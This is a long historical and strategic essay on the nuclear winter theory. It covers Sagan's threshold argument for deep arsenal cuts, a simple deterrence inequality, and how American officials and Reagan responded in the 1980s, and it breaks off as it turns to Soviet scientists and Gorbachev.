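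The comparison with the threshold is the weakest step in the argument, because the threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads is an average over very different attacks. Elsewhere in the article, Sagan put it at a few hundred explosions over cities, which produce smoke, or 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level, which mostly produce dust. An attack on silos would mainly involve ground-level explosions, and 2,200 warheads is near the bottom of the range for those.

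The TTAPS group had calculated a case like this, with 3,000 megatons on military targets and no fires. It assumed 25,000 tonnes of fine dust per megaton, or 75 million tonnes, somewhat below Sagan's dust threshold of 100 million. The model still produced severe cooling. A harsher case had 5,000 megatons and 150,000 tonnes of fine dust per megaton, or 750 million tonnes. Whether an attack that truly spared the cities would ruin the attacker therefore depended heavily on the amount of dust per megaton, which the group varied by a factor of six.

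Sagan answered that no real first strike would spare the cities. Many American silos stood among farmland and brush, but other targets, especially in Europe and Asia, were close enough to forests or towns that strikes on them would start very large fires. This is plausible for ports, airfields and command posts. It also fits Burr's finding that the American attack options supposedly designed to spare cities would have destroyed them.

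### The case for cutting arsenals below the threshold

Sagan considered several remedies that would have left the arsenals large. A treaty against aiming at cities could not be checked, because a missile's targets are coordinates in its guidance system, and the owner could restore the old ones an hour after inspectors left. Missile defences would let too many missiles through. Optimistic estimates were that 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would reach their targets, and 5 percent of 10,000 warheads is 500. The easiest defences to build would also intercept warheads close to the ground, and an attacker could still start fires by setting the warheads to explode when hit. Shelters would not help countries that had no part in the war.

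The remaining option was to reduce the number of weapons. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, and Sagan called for a cut of more than 90 percent. A cut of exactly 90 percent would leave 1,800, still inside his danger range. He also thought a prudent government should assume the threshold was below the low end of that range, 500 warheads. Getting below 500 would take a cut of more than 97 percent.

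He argued that deterrence could survive this. Around a thousand warheads was close to the size of the arsenals that governments in the 1950s and 1960s had described as ample for deterrence. By his estimate, the American arsenal had passed the threshold by itself in about 1953 and the Soviet one in about 1966. He also estimated that the two countries' total would not fall back below the threshold until about 2020 under the "Build-Down" proposal, in which each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one. "Deep Cuts", which began by halving the arsenals, could bring the total below it by 2000.

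The main reason for the cuts was to bring arsenals below the threshold, so that no computer fault, unauthorised launch or reckless leader could cause a nuclear winter. Above it, everyone had to trust every future leader and every machine. But the cuts would also remove the new deterrent that Sagan had just described, because a first strike defeats itself only if there are enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter. With fewer, an attacker has only retaliation to fear, as before. Sagan accepted this because he preferred making a nuclear winter impossible to relying on everyone's fear of causing one.

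### The argument as an inequality

A short formula makes it easier to see what the climate adds. A first strike pays only if

V > rR + sC

V is what the attacker gains if the strike works. R is the damage from retaliation and r is the chance that it comes. C is the damage to the attacker from a ruined climate and s is the chance of that. Traditional deterrence is the same formula without the last term. The numbers below are purely illustrative and in arbitrary units:

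1. Suppose V = 10, R = 100 and r = 0.05, so the attacker is almost certain that the victim cannot or will not reply. The expected cost of retaliation is 5, and the strike gains 5.
2. Now add C = 60 and s = 0.5. The expected climate damage is 30, and the strike loses 25.
3. The strike breaks even when sC equals the 5 that was left over, so s = 5/60, or about 8 percent.

An attacker once needed only to be confident of disarming the enemy, but must now also be more than 91 percent sure of avoiding a nuclear winter. These aims conflict because using more warheads makes both disarming the enemy and causing a nuclear winter more likely.

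By the same formula, the climate makes no difference when retaliation is likely enough. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the expected loss from retaliation alone is 20, which makes the strike a bad idea even without the smoke. With these numbers, the climate can change the decision only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 10 percent. In the early 1980s, when half of the American strategic warheads were on submarines, a Soviet leader would have needed extraordinary faith in a surprise attack to think the chance was that low. Nuclear winter was therefore a strong argument against a strike, but few leaders had reason to think such a strike would work anyway.

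A leader in a crisis, however, compares striking with waiting, and waiting may be dangerous too. Suppose that an enemy strike would do 130 units of harm, 100 from direct damage and 30 from expected climate damage. If the leader sees a 30 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected harm of 39. Striking first has an expected harm of only 25, including the risk of nuclear winter, so it looks better. But if the enemy also fears nuclear winter, and the leader knows this, the chance of an enemy attack might fall to 10 percent. The expected harm of waiting is then 13, which makes it the better choice. Fear of nuclear winter on one side might not be enough to prevent such a war. Both sides have to share the fear, and each has to know that the other does.

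### The threshold paradox

A known threshold could also protect an attacker whose first strike stays below it. Suppose that nuclear winter begins at exactly 1,000 warheads and both sides know it. The attacker uses 900. If the victim replies with 100 or more, the total reaches 1,000, and the victim's own survivors freeze along with everyone else. The attacker can therefore hope that the victim will hold back.

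Sagan raised this problem himself and thought it manageable. At two warheads per target, 900 warheads can cover 450 targets, less than half of the American silos and about a third of the Soviet ones. The victim would still have hundreds of missiles and its submarines, and good reason to retaliate, because doing nothing might invite another attack. It could hit a few important cities immediately, or wait months for the sky to clear and then retaliate on a large scale. The victim's dilemma was also not entirely new. Retaliation had never repaired the damage from a first strike, and deterrence had always relied on the attacker's fear that the victim would retaliate anyway.

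This reply is weaker at the lower numbers Sagan wanted. If each side had only 300 silos, an attacker could aim two warheads at each and use only 600, well below 1,000. Sagan admitted that this would make governments reluctant to begin disarming. He proposed that both sides keep forces an enemy could not destroy, such as submarines, and even help each other build them. He also wanted to return to single-warhead missiles, which give an attacker less of an advantage. Britain and France already had few fixed targets, and he relied on their submarines to deter a small first strike against either country.

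Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the incentive but does not remove it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, an attack with 900 has a 27 percent chance of crossing it. In the earlier example, that adds an expected climate loss of 16, far more than the gain of 5. The victim is also freer to retaliate. A reply with 300 warheads raises the chance of nuclear winter from 27 to 47 percent, whereas with a known threshold of 1,000 the same reply would raise it from zero to 100 percent.

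An attacker could still use up to 625 warheads before the expected climate harm exceeded 5. A strike that small would probably gain less and leave the victim with more weapons for retaliation, so the real incentive to strike would be weaker than in this calculation. Other people's doubts would not deter an attacker who was convinced that the threshold was close to 2,000.

The threshold may not exist. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), the *Foreign Affairs* article behind the phrase "nuclear autumn", rejected the idea of a sharp one. If damage rises gradually with the size of the war, an attacker has no safe limit to stay under, and the victim does not have to fear that one more warhead will cause a catastrophe. Most of the paradox then disappears. Sagan's target for disarmament does too, because no number of weapons is clearly safe, though cuts would still gradually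 reduce the risk.

The earlier climate calculations partly support both views. Cooling did change quickly over a certain range of smoke, but the smoke from a given number of warheads depends so much on the targets that no single number of warheads could mark the start of that range. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) looked for a policy that could avoid nuclear winter while keeping a deterrent. A summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he worked, treats the probability of catastrophe as rising with the size of the war and proposes a limit of 50 nuclear weapons worldwide. That limit is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the summary allows for changing it as research improves.

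### When only one side is afraid

A ruined climate would also harm a country that retaliates. In *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) argue that if only the potential victim fears nuclear winter, its threat to retaliate becomes less convincing, and an attack on it may become more likely. Each side therefore benefits if only the other is afraid. The side that worries less could also take more risks in a crisis, expecting the other to back down.

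American officials had a strategic motive for playing down nuclear winter, whether or not they thought the science was right. NATO thought it might not be able to defeat a conventional Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons, so it relied on the threat of using them to deter one. That threat would be less believable if everyone understood that carrying it out might starve Americans. NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023) describes concern in the American defence community about such "boomerang effects", and about how wider understanding of them would affect the credibility of deterrence.

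Scouras and colleagues suggest that if both sides fear nuclear winter, their leaders may trust each other to avoid a large war and so see less danger in starting a small one. *Really Cold War*, a 1984 opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, had made almost the same argument as a recommendation. It claimed that the risk of rapid escalation to an all-out war "virtually disappears" after TTAPS, so NATO could credibly threaten to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Keeping such a war small would be hard, because commanders would have to stop before they had used enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter, and nobody knows how many that is. By Sagan's account, even most military planners thought that a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain.

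### Hawks and doves draw opposite conclusions

Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 review article in *World Politics*, compared how different sides of the nuclear debate had used the nuclear winter finding. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, modernised forces, less environmentally damaging weapons and strategic defences. Doves used it to argue for mutual assured destruction, arms control or complete disarmament. Rueter and Kalil concluded that both camps had responded ideologically, and they had a higher opinion of a third, more flexible group, the "pragmatic Center".

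The hawks wanted to lower s in the inequality by changing the weapons and the targets. If large explosions near cities cause nuclear winter, a country can buy accurate missiles with small warheads and aim them away from cities. Sagan noted that a one-kiloton warhead that burrows two or three metres into the ground before it explodes leaves a crater about 60 metres across. If missiles could land within about 35 metres of their targets, such warheads could destroy even very strong silos with little fire or dust, and several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter.

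Sagan thought it would be a disaster to develop weapons that could destroy silos without harming the climate. They would be perfect for a first strike, so an enemy might take their development as a sign that one was coming. Both sides would also go through a long period with enough new weapons to make a first strike tempting and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter.

The best-known strategist on the other side was Albert Wohlstetter, who had advised Washington for 35 years and discussed nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985. *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the same year, asked whether a shift to small weapons would make nuclear war "thinkable" again. This was an old disagreement between people who expect deterrence to fail at some point, and so want weapons that would do less damage when it does, and people who worry that such weapons make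 failure more likely. Nuclear winter made both concerns more serious but did not settle which danger was greater.

Two papers from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much work for the American military, show how much analysts could disagree even when they accepted the same climate results for the sake of argument. Philip Romero (1984), in *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy*, expected the threat of nuclear winter to constrain planning without transforming it. Reserve forces would stop planning direct attacks on cities. Each phase of a nuclear campaign would become much smaller, while the war as a whole would last longer, partly because worthwhile targets would be hard to find. This is close to the slow war that Odom had imagined when he drafted PD-59, before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. Romero pointed out that many of these changes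 followed from technical trends older than TTAPS.

Romero also expected both sides to move their forces to take advantage of nuclear winter, and then to look for ways to counter each other's moves. Sagan's example was a country putting its missile silos in cities and forests, so that any attack on them would be sure to start enormous fires. This follows from the logic of a self-defeating first strike, because the fires would increase the harm to the attacker, but they would also burn the country's own people. Sagan thought governments would probably reject the idea as too dangerous.

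Five months after Romero, Gertler (1985) reached a more dramatic conclusion in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*. He thought nuclear winter would radically affect targeting and the theory of deterrence, and would erase the distinction between battlefield and longer-range nuclear weapons. Countries might have to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and cause less blast and fire. He also suggested that the great powers might need to intervene more often abroad to keep the peace among countries able to build nuclear weapons. All of this depended on both superpowers taking the danger seriously, and Gertler stressed the need to make them do so.

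The doves also disagreed among themselves. Those who valued nuclear winter as an extra deterrent had a reason to keep arsenals large enough to cause it, but others wanted to make it impossible, which meant giving up that deterrent. According to Reason, both the nuclear freeze campaign and supporters of unilateral disarmament took up the idea of nuclear winter. A freeze would have stopped both sides from adding weapons, but by itself it would have left the arsenals about ten times larger than Sagan's threshold. Sagan and Turco later went further than the 1983 article. Rueter and Kalil report that they wrote that if the threshold turned out to be about a hundred weapons on each side, this would be a reason to move quickly to abolish nuclear weapons.

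The nuclear winter finding counted heavily against a large attack on cities, and few people on either side disputed that. People on every side could still use it, because it left open whether to respond by changing the weapons, the targets or the size of the arsenals. They mostly chose the response they had favoured before 1983.

### "Self-assured destruction" and the planners who were not convinced

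In 2012, Alan Robock and Brian Toon renamed Sagan's argument "self-assured destruction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in contrast to mutual assured destruction, because the attacker would be destroyed even without retaliation. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapons* (2018) tested the idea on the country best placed to survive its own attack, a rich one with plenty of farmland. It estimated the hunger and economic damage that such a country would suffer after using 7,000, 1,000 or 100 weapons, and put the limit at 100, above which the damage at home would be unacceptable even if nobody fired back.

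One objection is that self-assured destruction deters only planners who believe it would happen. A planner who doubts the science will set s close to zero. In the worked example, a planner who puts the chance of nuclear winter at 5 percent expects to lose only 3 from the climate effects, and so still expects a net gain of 2 from the strike.

Anyone who takes the worst forecasts seriously has a good reply to this. The example set C, the loss from a ruined climate, at 60, which is less than the loss from retaliation. If a ruined climate would instead end the attacker's society and C is 1,000, the break-even chance falls from 8 percent to half a percent. A planner would then need to be at least 99.5 percent sure that a strike would not cause nuclear winter, and the research has never justified that much confidence. But the reply works only on people who weigh small chances of enormous losses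 this way. Many planners thought nuclear war was already so terrible that a further catastrophe would change nothing. Scouras and colleagues call this illogical, since it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions, but they concede that the prospect of a further catastrophe will not affect the decisions of planners who think this way.

In 1991, Rueter and Kalil named several prominent recent books on nuclear strategy and defence that did not discuss nuclear winter, including Caspar Weinberger's account of his years as Secretary of Defense. More than thirty years later, Scouras and colleagues found no sign that any nuclear state had changed its war plans because of nuclear winter.

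## How nuclear winter reached Washington and what moved Reagan

War planners may have ignored nuclear winter, but a president who took it seriously could have overruled them. Reagan called it possible in a secret meeting in 1984 and in an interview the next year. However, he had been saying in public that nobody could win a nuclear war since the spring of 1982, shortly before Crutzen and Birks published their paper on smoke. Even if he believed in nuclear winter, it may not have changed his mind.

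### The public launch

Sagan took nuclear winter to the public almost two months before the TTAPS paper appeared. On 30 October 1983 he published an article about it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A two-day conference on the long-term biological effects of nuclear war opened in Washington the next day, with Sagan and the Stanford ecologist Paul Ehrlich as its leading speakers. According to *Reason*, the organisers had hired a public relations firm that April, and the campaign cost about $100,000. The firm's chairman thought the American invasion of Grenada a few days before the conference had also helped, because the military restricted coverage and reporters soon came home needing something else to write about.

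James Pollack and Brian Toon, who helped write the TTAPS paper, worked for NASA and faced pressure there not to present the work (National Security Archive, 2022). Sagan worked for a university and could speak freely. On 20 November, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan joined the televised discussion that followed. Knoblauch (2014), a historian of Cold War popular culture, estimates that he warned tens of millions of Americans about nuclear winter in that one appearance. Sagan also toured college campuses and kept up the campaign until mid-1984.

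### What government scientists thought

Government scientists had been reaching similar results in private. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024) collects declassified American studies, including an internal report that the Livermore laboratory finished on 15 August 1983, eleven weeks before the *Parade* article. The Livermore team assumed a war of about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons that burned 13 billion tonnes of fuel in cities and forests. They calculated that the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90 percent or more, and that land there would cool by 5 to 10°C on average and by up to 30°C in the middle of the continents.

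This check was not fully independent, because the Livermore team knew the TTAPS findings from a longer version that had been circulating privately since the spring. They also assumed that wind and rain would move and remove the soot as they do in a normal atmosphere, which they knew was wrong but could not correct. Still, they worked for a nuclear weapons laboratory and had no obvious reason to make nuclear war look worse, and they described their results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS.

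Edward Teller, who had founded Livermore and was promoting SDI, looked for ways to refute or weaken the theory, but even he conceded in print that the "possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded". The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, was reluctant at first to pay for a large research programme. By February 1984 the agency was describing the cooling in briefing charts as "atmospheric trauma" and warning of "serious potential for severe consequences". Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons admitted that the Pentagon, and scientists in general, should be "a bit chagrined" at having overlooked the smoke.

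The same people had serious doubts about the numbers. Livermore's Michael MacCracken wrote in December 1983 that scientists had "only the very crudest indications of what will occur" to the climate. In May 1985 he reported large drops in summer temperatures in several regions, but no sign of the long deep freeze in TTAPS. When Pentagon officials stressed the uncertainty in public, they were therefore repeating what their own experts believed. They said much less about those experts' belief that the damage might be enormous.

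### The Pentagon's answer to Congress

In July 1984, Sagan testified at the Joint Economic Committee of Congress's hearings on the consequences of nuclear war. Knoblauch describes Congress as largely unresponsive to him, with William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, as his only supporter. But William Cohen, a Republican senator from Maine, was interested enough to sponsor a legal requirement that the Pentagon evaluate the problem in detail.

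The evaluation, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), came in March 1985. Weinberger accepted that a major war might cool at least the northern middle latitudes, but said nobody could yet predict the size or length of the cooling "even in gross terms", or tell whether it would matter as much as the immediate destruction. He concluded that American deterrence policy, including SDI, was "fundamentally sound". He cited cuts in the number and total explosive power of American weapons, and improvements in their accuracy, as evidence that the United States already tried to limit unwanted damage.

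The report was 17 pages long, and Cohen doubted that was enough for the evaluation he had asked for. He also complained that it left out the effects on military operations and living things. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called it "mostly mush". Burr notes that the Pentagon made no serious effort to make its war plans less destructive until the late 1980s.

Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued about the report at a House hearing on 14 March. *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Sagan would have given it a D as a student paper, or perhaps a C minus if he were in a good mood. He complained that it ignored the effects on food, wildlife and society and used the science to defend existing administration policies. Perle replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan and would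 not give his testimony even an F. Sagan also proposed a joint American and Soviet research team, but Perle rejected the idea because he thought Soviet scientists let politics bias their findings.

Perle argued that an effective deterrent was the best assurance against nuclear winter. His argument is consistent, since the worse a war would be, the stronger the reason to prevent it. But the same reasoning would support any policy whose backers believed it prevented war, whether that meant more missiles or far fewer. It also leaves out what would happen if deterrence failed. The amount of smoke would then depend on how many weapons each side had and where it had aimed them. Cohen had wanted the Pentagon to study such questions.

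Research money was also short. Officials had discussed a five-year programme costing $50 million, or about $10 million a year. The government spent about $3.5 million in the 1985 fiscal year and planned $5.5 million for 1986, but made no commitment after that. Burr cites a report in *Science* that Keyworth was unwilling to press other agencies hard for the money.

The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the auditing arm of Congress, judged the theory plausible but very uncertain. The auditors found that the administration thought it too early to change any policy and that outside experts disagreed on what should change. The White House science office objected that merely discussing the policy implications gave the theory more validity than it deserved. It wanted the review's tone changed, but the auditors refused.

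Other parts of the government had hardly begun to think about the problem. In 1985, a consultants' report to the Pentagon raised concerns about civil defence after a nuclear winter. In the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a spokesman for the federal civil defence agency acknowledged that it "has not gone into the long-range implications".

The treatment of fire in the war plan is better evidence of what the military thought than any statement to Congress. By the late 1980s the physicist Harold Brode, whose earlier work the TTAPS group had used, had developed models that predicted fire damage from a nuclear strike well enough for target planners to use. Military officials considered the models and rejected them. Cost was one reason, but according to Burr the main one was that planners could achieve the required damage without counting fire.

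In 1988 a panel of agricultural and weather experts reviewed SCOPE's findings on farming for a White House committee. It concluded that a 15°C drop lasting a single month of the growing season would probably destroy the whole corn and soybean crop as far south as 36 degrees north, roughly the latitude of northern Arkansas. The panel thought SCOPE's worst case might be "a gross underestimation" of the effects on people. Burr found no sign that the White House publicised the panel's report, which went unnoticed at the time.

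### What Reagan said before anyone had heard of nuclear winter

Comparing dates is the simplest way to test whether nuclear winter changed Reagan's mind.

| Date | Event | Time before or after the *Parade* article |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 1982 | Reagan's first full briefing on the nuclear war plan | 20 months before |
| 31 March 1982 | He tells a press conference that a nuclear war would have no winners | 19 months before |
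| 17 April 1982 | Radio address with the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | 18 months before |
| 23 March 1983 | He announces SDI | 7 months before |
| 10 October 1983 | He records watching *The Day After* in his diary | 20 days before |
| November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer 83 | 1 to 2 weeks after |
| 16 January 1984 | Conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow | 11 weeks after |
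| 14 February 1984 | He tells a British visitor that nuclear winter is theoretically possible | 15 weeks after |
| 11 February 1985 | He discusses nuclear winter in an interview | 15 months after |

These dates rule out TTAPS as the origin of the famous sentence. Even the Crutzen and Birks paper on smoke did not appear until June 1982. In his address (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age "had to recognize" the idea, so he was not presenting it as new or as his own.

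Reagan feared nuclear weapons before he became president. At the Republican convention in August 1976, he described missiles that could reach their targets within minutes and virtually destroy the civilised world. He did not need climate science to believe this, since the blast, fires and radiation from thousands of warheads would have been enough to cause such destruction.

However, this fear had not stopped Reagan from signing NSDD-13 in October 1981, with its demand that the United States "must prevail" in a nuclear war. In Boston Review, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that he began to speak differently in public the following spring because of the protest movement, particularly the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze as a threat both to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election.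 McFarlane led a group of officials from across the government who each had to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. He told them to reach four kinds of audience in every city they visited, including a college and a drive-time radio show. This effort began in the spring of 1982, at the same time as Reagan's radio address.

The address supports Wittner, since immediately after the sentence about nuclear war, Reagan told those who protested against it, "I'm with you." Von Hippel also credits the protests for Reagan's words. In the summer of 1982, the head of the government's overseas information agency reported with satisfaction that foreign audiences had noticed that the president understood the peace movement's fears. One conservative activist complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

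This is good evidence of why Reagan said the sentence at that moment, but weaker evidence of whether he meant it. He also fought the freeze in Congress, and in November 1982 he accused Soviet agents of starting it. Wittner's evidence comes partly from interviews that former officials gave years later, when the arms treaties looked like a success and the officials had less reason to be embarrassed about having listened to protesters.

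The war-plan briefing may also have influenced Reagan. History News Network describes it as the first full one he received, more than a year after he took office, and it came seven weeks before the radio address. Its estimates of American losses might well have led him to conclude that nobody could win. But only the timing connects the briefing to the address, and Reagan had feared such a war for years.

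The freeze movement best explains the date and audience of the 1982 address, but Reagan's older fear better explains why he kept using the sentence after the movement had faded.

### The autumn and winter of 1983

Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow in the months around the launch of the nuclear winter theory, so the theory had its best chance of influencing him then. Several other frightening events happened at about the same time, which makes it hard to identify what caused the change.

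Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David before it aired. In his diary for 10 October he called the film very effective and wrote that it had left him greatly depressed, so he was already thinking about the aftermath of a nuclear war twenty days before the *Parade* article. He concluded in the same entry that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure such a war never happened. Perle later drew much the same conclusion from nuclear winter. On 22 October, Reagan (1983), in *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction*, told the country that "no issue concerns me more" than getting a breakthrough in arms reductions.

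Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. American intelligence was divided on how much of this fear was genuine. The National Security Archive (2014) quotes a memo from early 1984 in which John McMahon, the acting head of the CIA, noted that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilise their own people. By March 1984 Reagan himself was asking how much of the Soviet fear was genuine.

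Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983 shows that he was already inclined to believe the Soviets really feared an attack. He thought they were so paranoid about it that Washington should tell them nobody there intended to attack, without being soft on them. In the same entry, he described another briefing on the nuclear war plan as a most sobering experience. He wrote this less than three weeks after the *Parade* article, but the worries he recorded were about Soviet fear and the American plan.

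In a speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan told Moscow that the two countries' most important common interest was to avoid war and reduce their weapons. He added that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms", meaning their elimination. The speech is the best candidate for a change that nuclear winter helped to cause, because it came after the *Parade* article, the conference and TTAPS.

The case is weak, though. Jack Matlock, who wrote most of the speech, had joined the White House staff some months earlier. He recalled that the people who hired him said the president had decided it was time to negotiate with the Soviets. If Matlock remembered correctly, Reagan had probably decided this before he could have read about nuclear winter in *Parade*. Wittner attributes the speech to the missile protests in Europe and the failure of the talks on intermediate-range weapons, which had rattled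 Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz. Able Archer could have made the speech more urgent, but it also came too late to explain the original decision.

Four weeks after the speech, Reagan discussed nuclear winter with Neil Kinnock, leader of the British Labour Party and a critic of nuclear weapons. The White House's *Summary of President's Meeting with British Opposition Leader Neil Kinnock* (1984), then secret, shows that Reagan said early in the meeting that a war between the superpowers would have "no real victor". Nuclear winter came up only later, when Kinnock mentioned it as a possible result of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Reagan agreed that it was "theoretically possible". He said he had seriously discussed the consequences of nuclear war and wished Soviet leaders would study them as carefully as he had.

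In his conversation with Kinnock, Reagan ruled out victory in a nuclear war before anyone mentioned the climate, so nuclear winter was at most an extra reason for something he already believed. It also did not make him doubt deterrence. In the same half hour, he told Kinnock that nuclear weapons had been a key factor in preventing war, and wondered whether the United States would have bombed Japan if Tokyo could have retaliated against San Francisco or Chicago.

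### The interview of 11 February 1985

Reagan's fullest known comment on nuclear winter came a year later, when reporters interviewed him in the Oval Office. Burr takes it as a sign that Reagan accepted the theory. The full transcript at the Reagan Library (1985) shows that he raised the subject himself when asked about SDI.

A reporter asked whether he wanted a shield for the whole population or only for American missiles. Reagan's answer had four steps:

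1. Even an attack on missile sites would kill a great many people, because nobody can confine the effects of nuclear weapons.
2. "A great many reputable scientists" were now warning that such a war could end in "no victory for anyone", because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it.
3. In the nineteenth century a volcano had changed the weather so much that it snowed in July in temperate countries. If one volcano could do that, a whole nuclear exchange might cause the nuclear winter that scientists were discussing. "It's possible," he said.
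4. The United States should therefore not put its defences "around this place or that place", but should stop the missiles from reaching any target.

He did not name the volcano, but he evidently meant Tambora and the cold summer of 1816. This was a reasonable comparison for a politician to make, although volcanoes cool the Earth with sulphur particles that mainly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it. The comparison also suggests that someone had explained the theory to him or that he had read about it with some attention.

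The argument gives some support to SDI, which Sagan opposed. If smoke from an attack on missile silos would harm the whole country, protecting only the silos makes little sense. But Reagan wanted a defence that would stop "all or at least the bulk" of the missiles, and Sagan had already argued that those that got through could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. At the House hearing a month later, he called SDI a "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

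Reason argued that even an imperfect shield could greatly reduce the deaths and the effect on the climate. This argument is more persuasive if, as Thompson and Schneider later argued, there is no sharp threshold, because each warhead stopped would then reduce the smoke a little. But it works only if the other side does not build more missiles to make up for the ones it expects to lose.

Reagan announced SDI seven months before the *Parade* article, so nuclear winter did not lead him to it. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) argued that the threat of retaliation had kept the peace for more than three decades but that the country should look for something better. By 1985 he was also using nuclear winter as an argument for the programme. He wanted deep cuts in offensive weapons, which were Sagan's remedy for nuclear winter, but when the reporters asked whether he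 would give up SDI research if Moscow agreed to such cuts, he said no.

Reagan also linked the missile shield to his best-known sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won. In an address preserved by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he repeats that statement and, in the next sentence, hopes to rid the world of nuclear weapons partly by "finding a reliable defense against them".

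Elsewhere in the interview, Reagan said the Soviet Union did not have enough of a margin of military superiority to be tempted to strike first. Later he said an attacker facing a missile defence would have to wonder whether enough of its missiles would get through to prevent the victim from hitting back. In both answers the attacker is deterred by fear of retaliation. Reagan did not mention Sagan's claim that a first strike would defeat itself through its effect on the climate, though it was relevant to both. He seems to have accepted that nuclear winter could make a war even more terrible, but not Sagan's strategic argument.

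### Whether nuclear winter changed American policy

Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most detailed history of the subject, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, concluded that the theory was plausible but had little influence on policy. In an earlier article, summarised by Knoblauch, he argued that the Reagan administration co-opted nuclear winter to promote deterrence and even SDI. The Weinberger report, Perle's testimony and Reagan's interview fit this description. So does the research budget of a few million dollars a year, because a government that expected the findings to change its plans would probably have spent more.

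Paul Rubinson, another historian, has made the best-known case that nuclear winter mattered more than this. He argues that it gave scientists in both countries a way to challenge their governments' claims about nuclear war, and that it helped to end the Cold War. But much of his case rests on Soviet examples, including dissidents who used nuclear winter against their own government and leaders such as Gorbachev who listened. According to Knoblauch, Rubinson agrees that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter.

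A more promising objection to Badash is that nuclear winter could have influenced Reagan indirectly, through voters. Sagan reached an enormous audience just before an election year. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told Wittner that public fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability" during the 1984 campaign. Congress was also refusing to pay for some new weapons unless the administration negotiated seriously. If warnings of nuclear winter added to public fear, they could have pushed Reagan towards the talks even if the science never directly led him or his officials to change a policy.

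Nuclear winter could have influenced Reagan through public opinion, but this is very hard to show. The freeze movement was already strong in 1982, and voters were also worried by *The Day After* and the new missiles in Europe. Wittner makes the strongest available case that public pressure moved Reagan, but his essay does not mention nuclear winter. Measuring its separate effect would require polls that asked the same people about nuclear war before and after they heard of nuclear winter, and evidence that the change in their answers reached the White House. Badash's verdict therefore seems right about American weapons, targeting and strategy, and probably right about Reagan's diplomacy, though that is less certain.

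Reagan's own beliefs are harder to establish than his government's policies, because presidents speak for effect and other people write many of their words. His conversation with Kinnock is useful because the record was secret and he expressed the same view there as in public a year later. But he was trying to persuade a foreign critic, and the record is a staff member's summary. His diary is more private. It shows that a television film and a briefing on the war plan upset him, but nobody has produced an equally clear entry about nuclear winter.

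The archives may hold more evidence. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide for researchers, lists several folders on nuclear winter in the files of Keyworth and of the National Security Council staff who worked on Europe and the Soviet Union. It also lists a file under Sagan's name. Some of the papers may still be secret. The folders show that Reagan's advisers collected material on the subject, but they are poor evidence of what the president read. A memo with his handwriting in the margin, or notes of a meeting in which he gave nuclear winter as a reason for a decision, would be a good reason to revise Badash's verdict.

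## How nuclear winter reached Moscow and what moved Gorbachev

There is better evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev than that it influenced Reagan, because Gorbachev said so himself. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". The scientist behind the Soviet research on the subject was also one of his advisers. But Gorbachev made the remark fifteen years after the Geneva summit, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to want an end to the arms race, several of which predated TTAPS.

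### The scientists who carried the idea

The most important contacts between American and Soviet scientists in these years began with missile defence. In the late 1960s American physicists had helped persuade their Soviet colleagues that such defences were futile and would speed up the arms race. A few months after Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, a new group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Federation of American Scientists asking whether the Americans had changed their minds. Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who chaired the federation, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that they had not (von Hippel, 2013). The group then invited the Americans to Moscow for talks that November.

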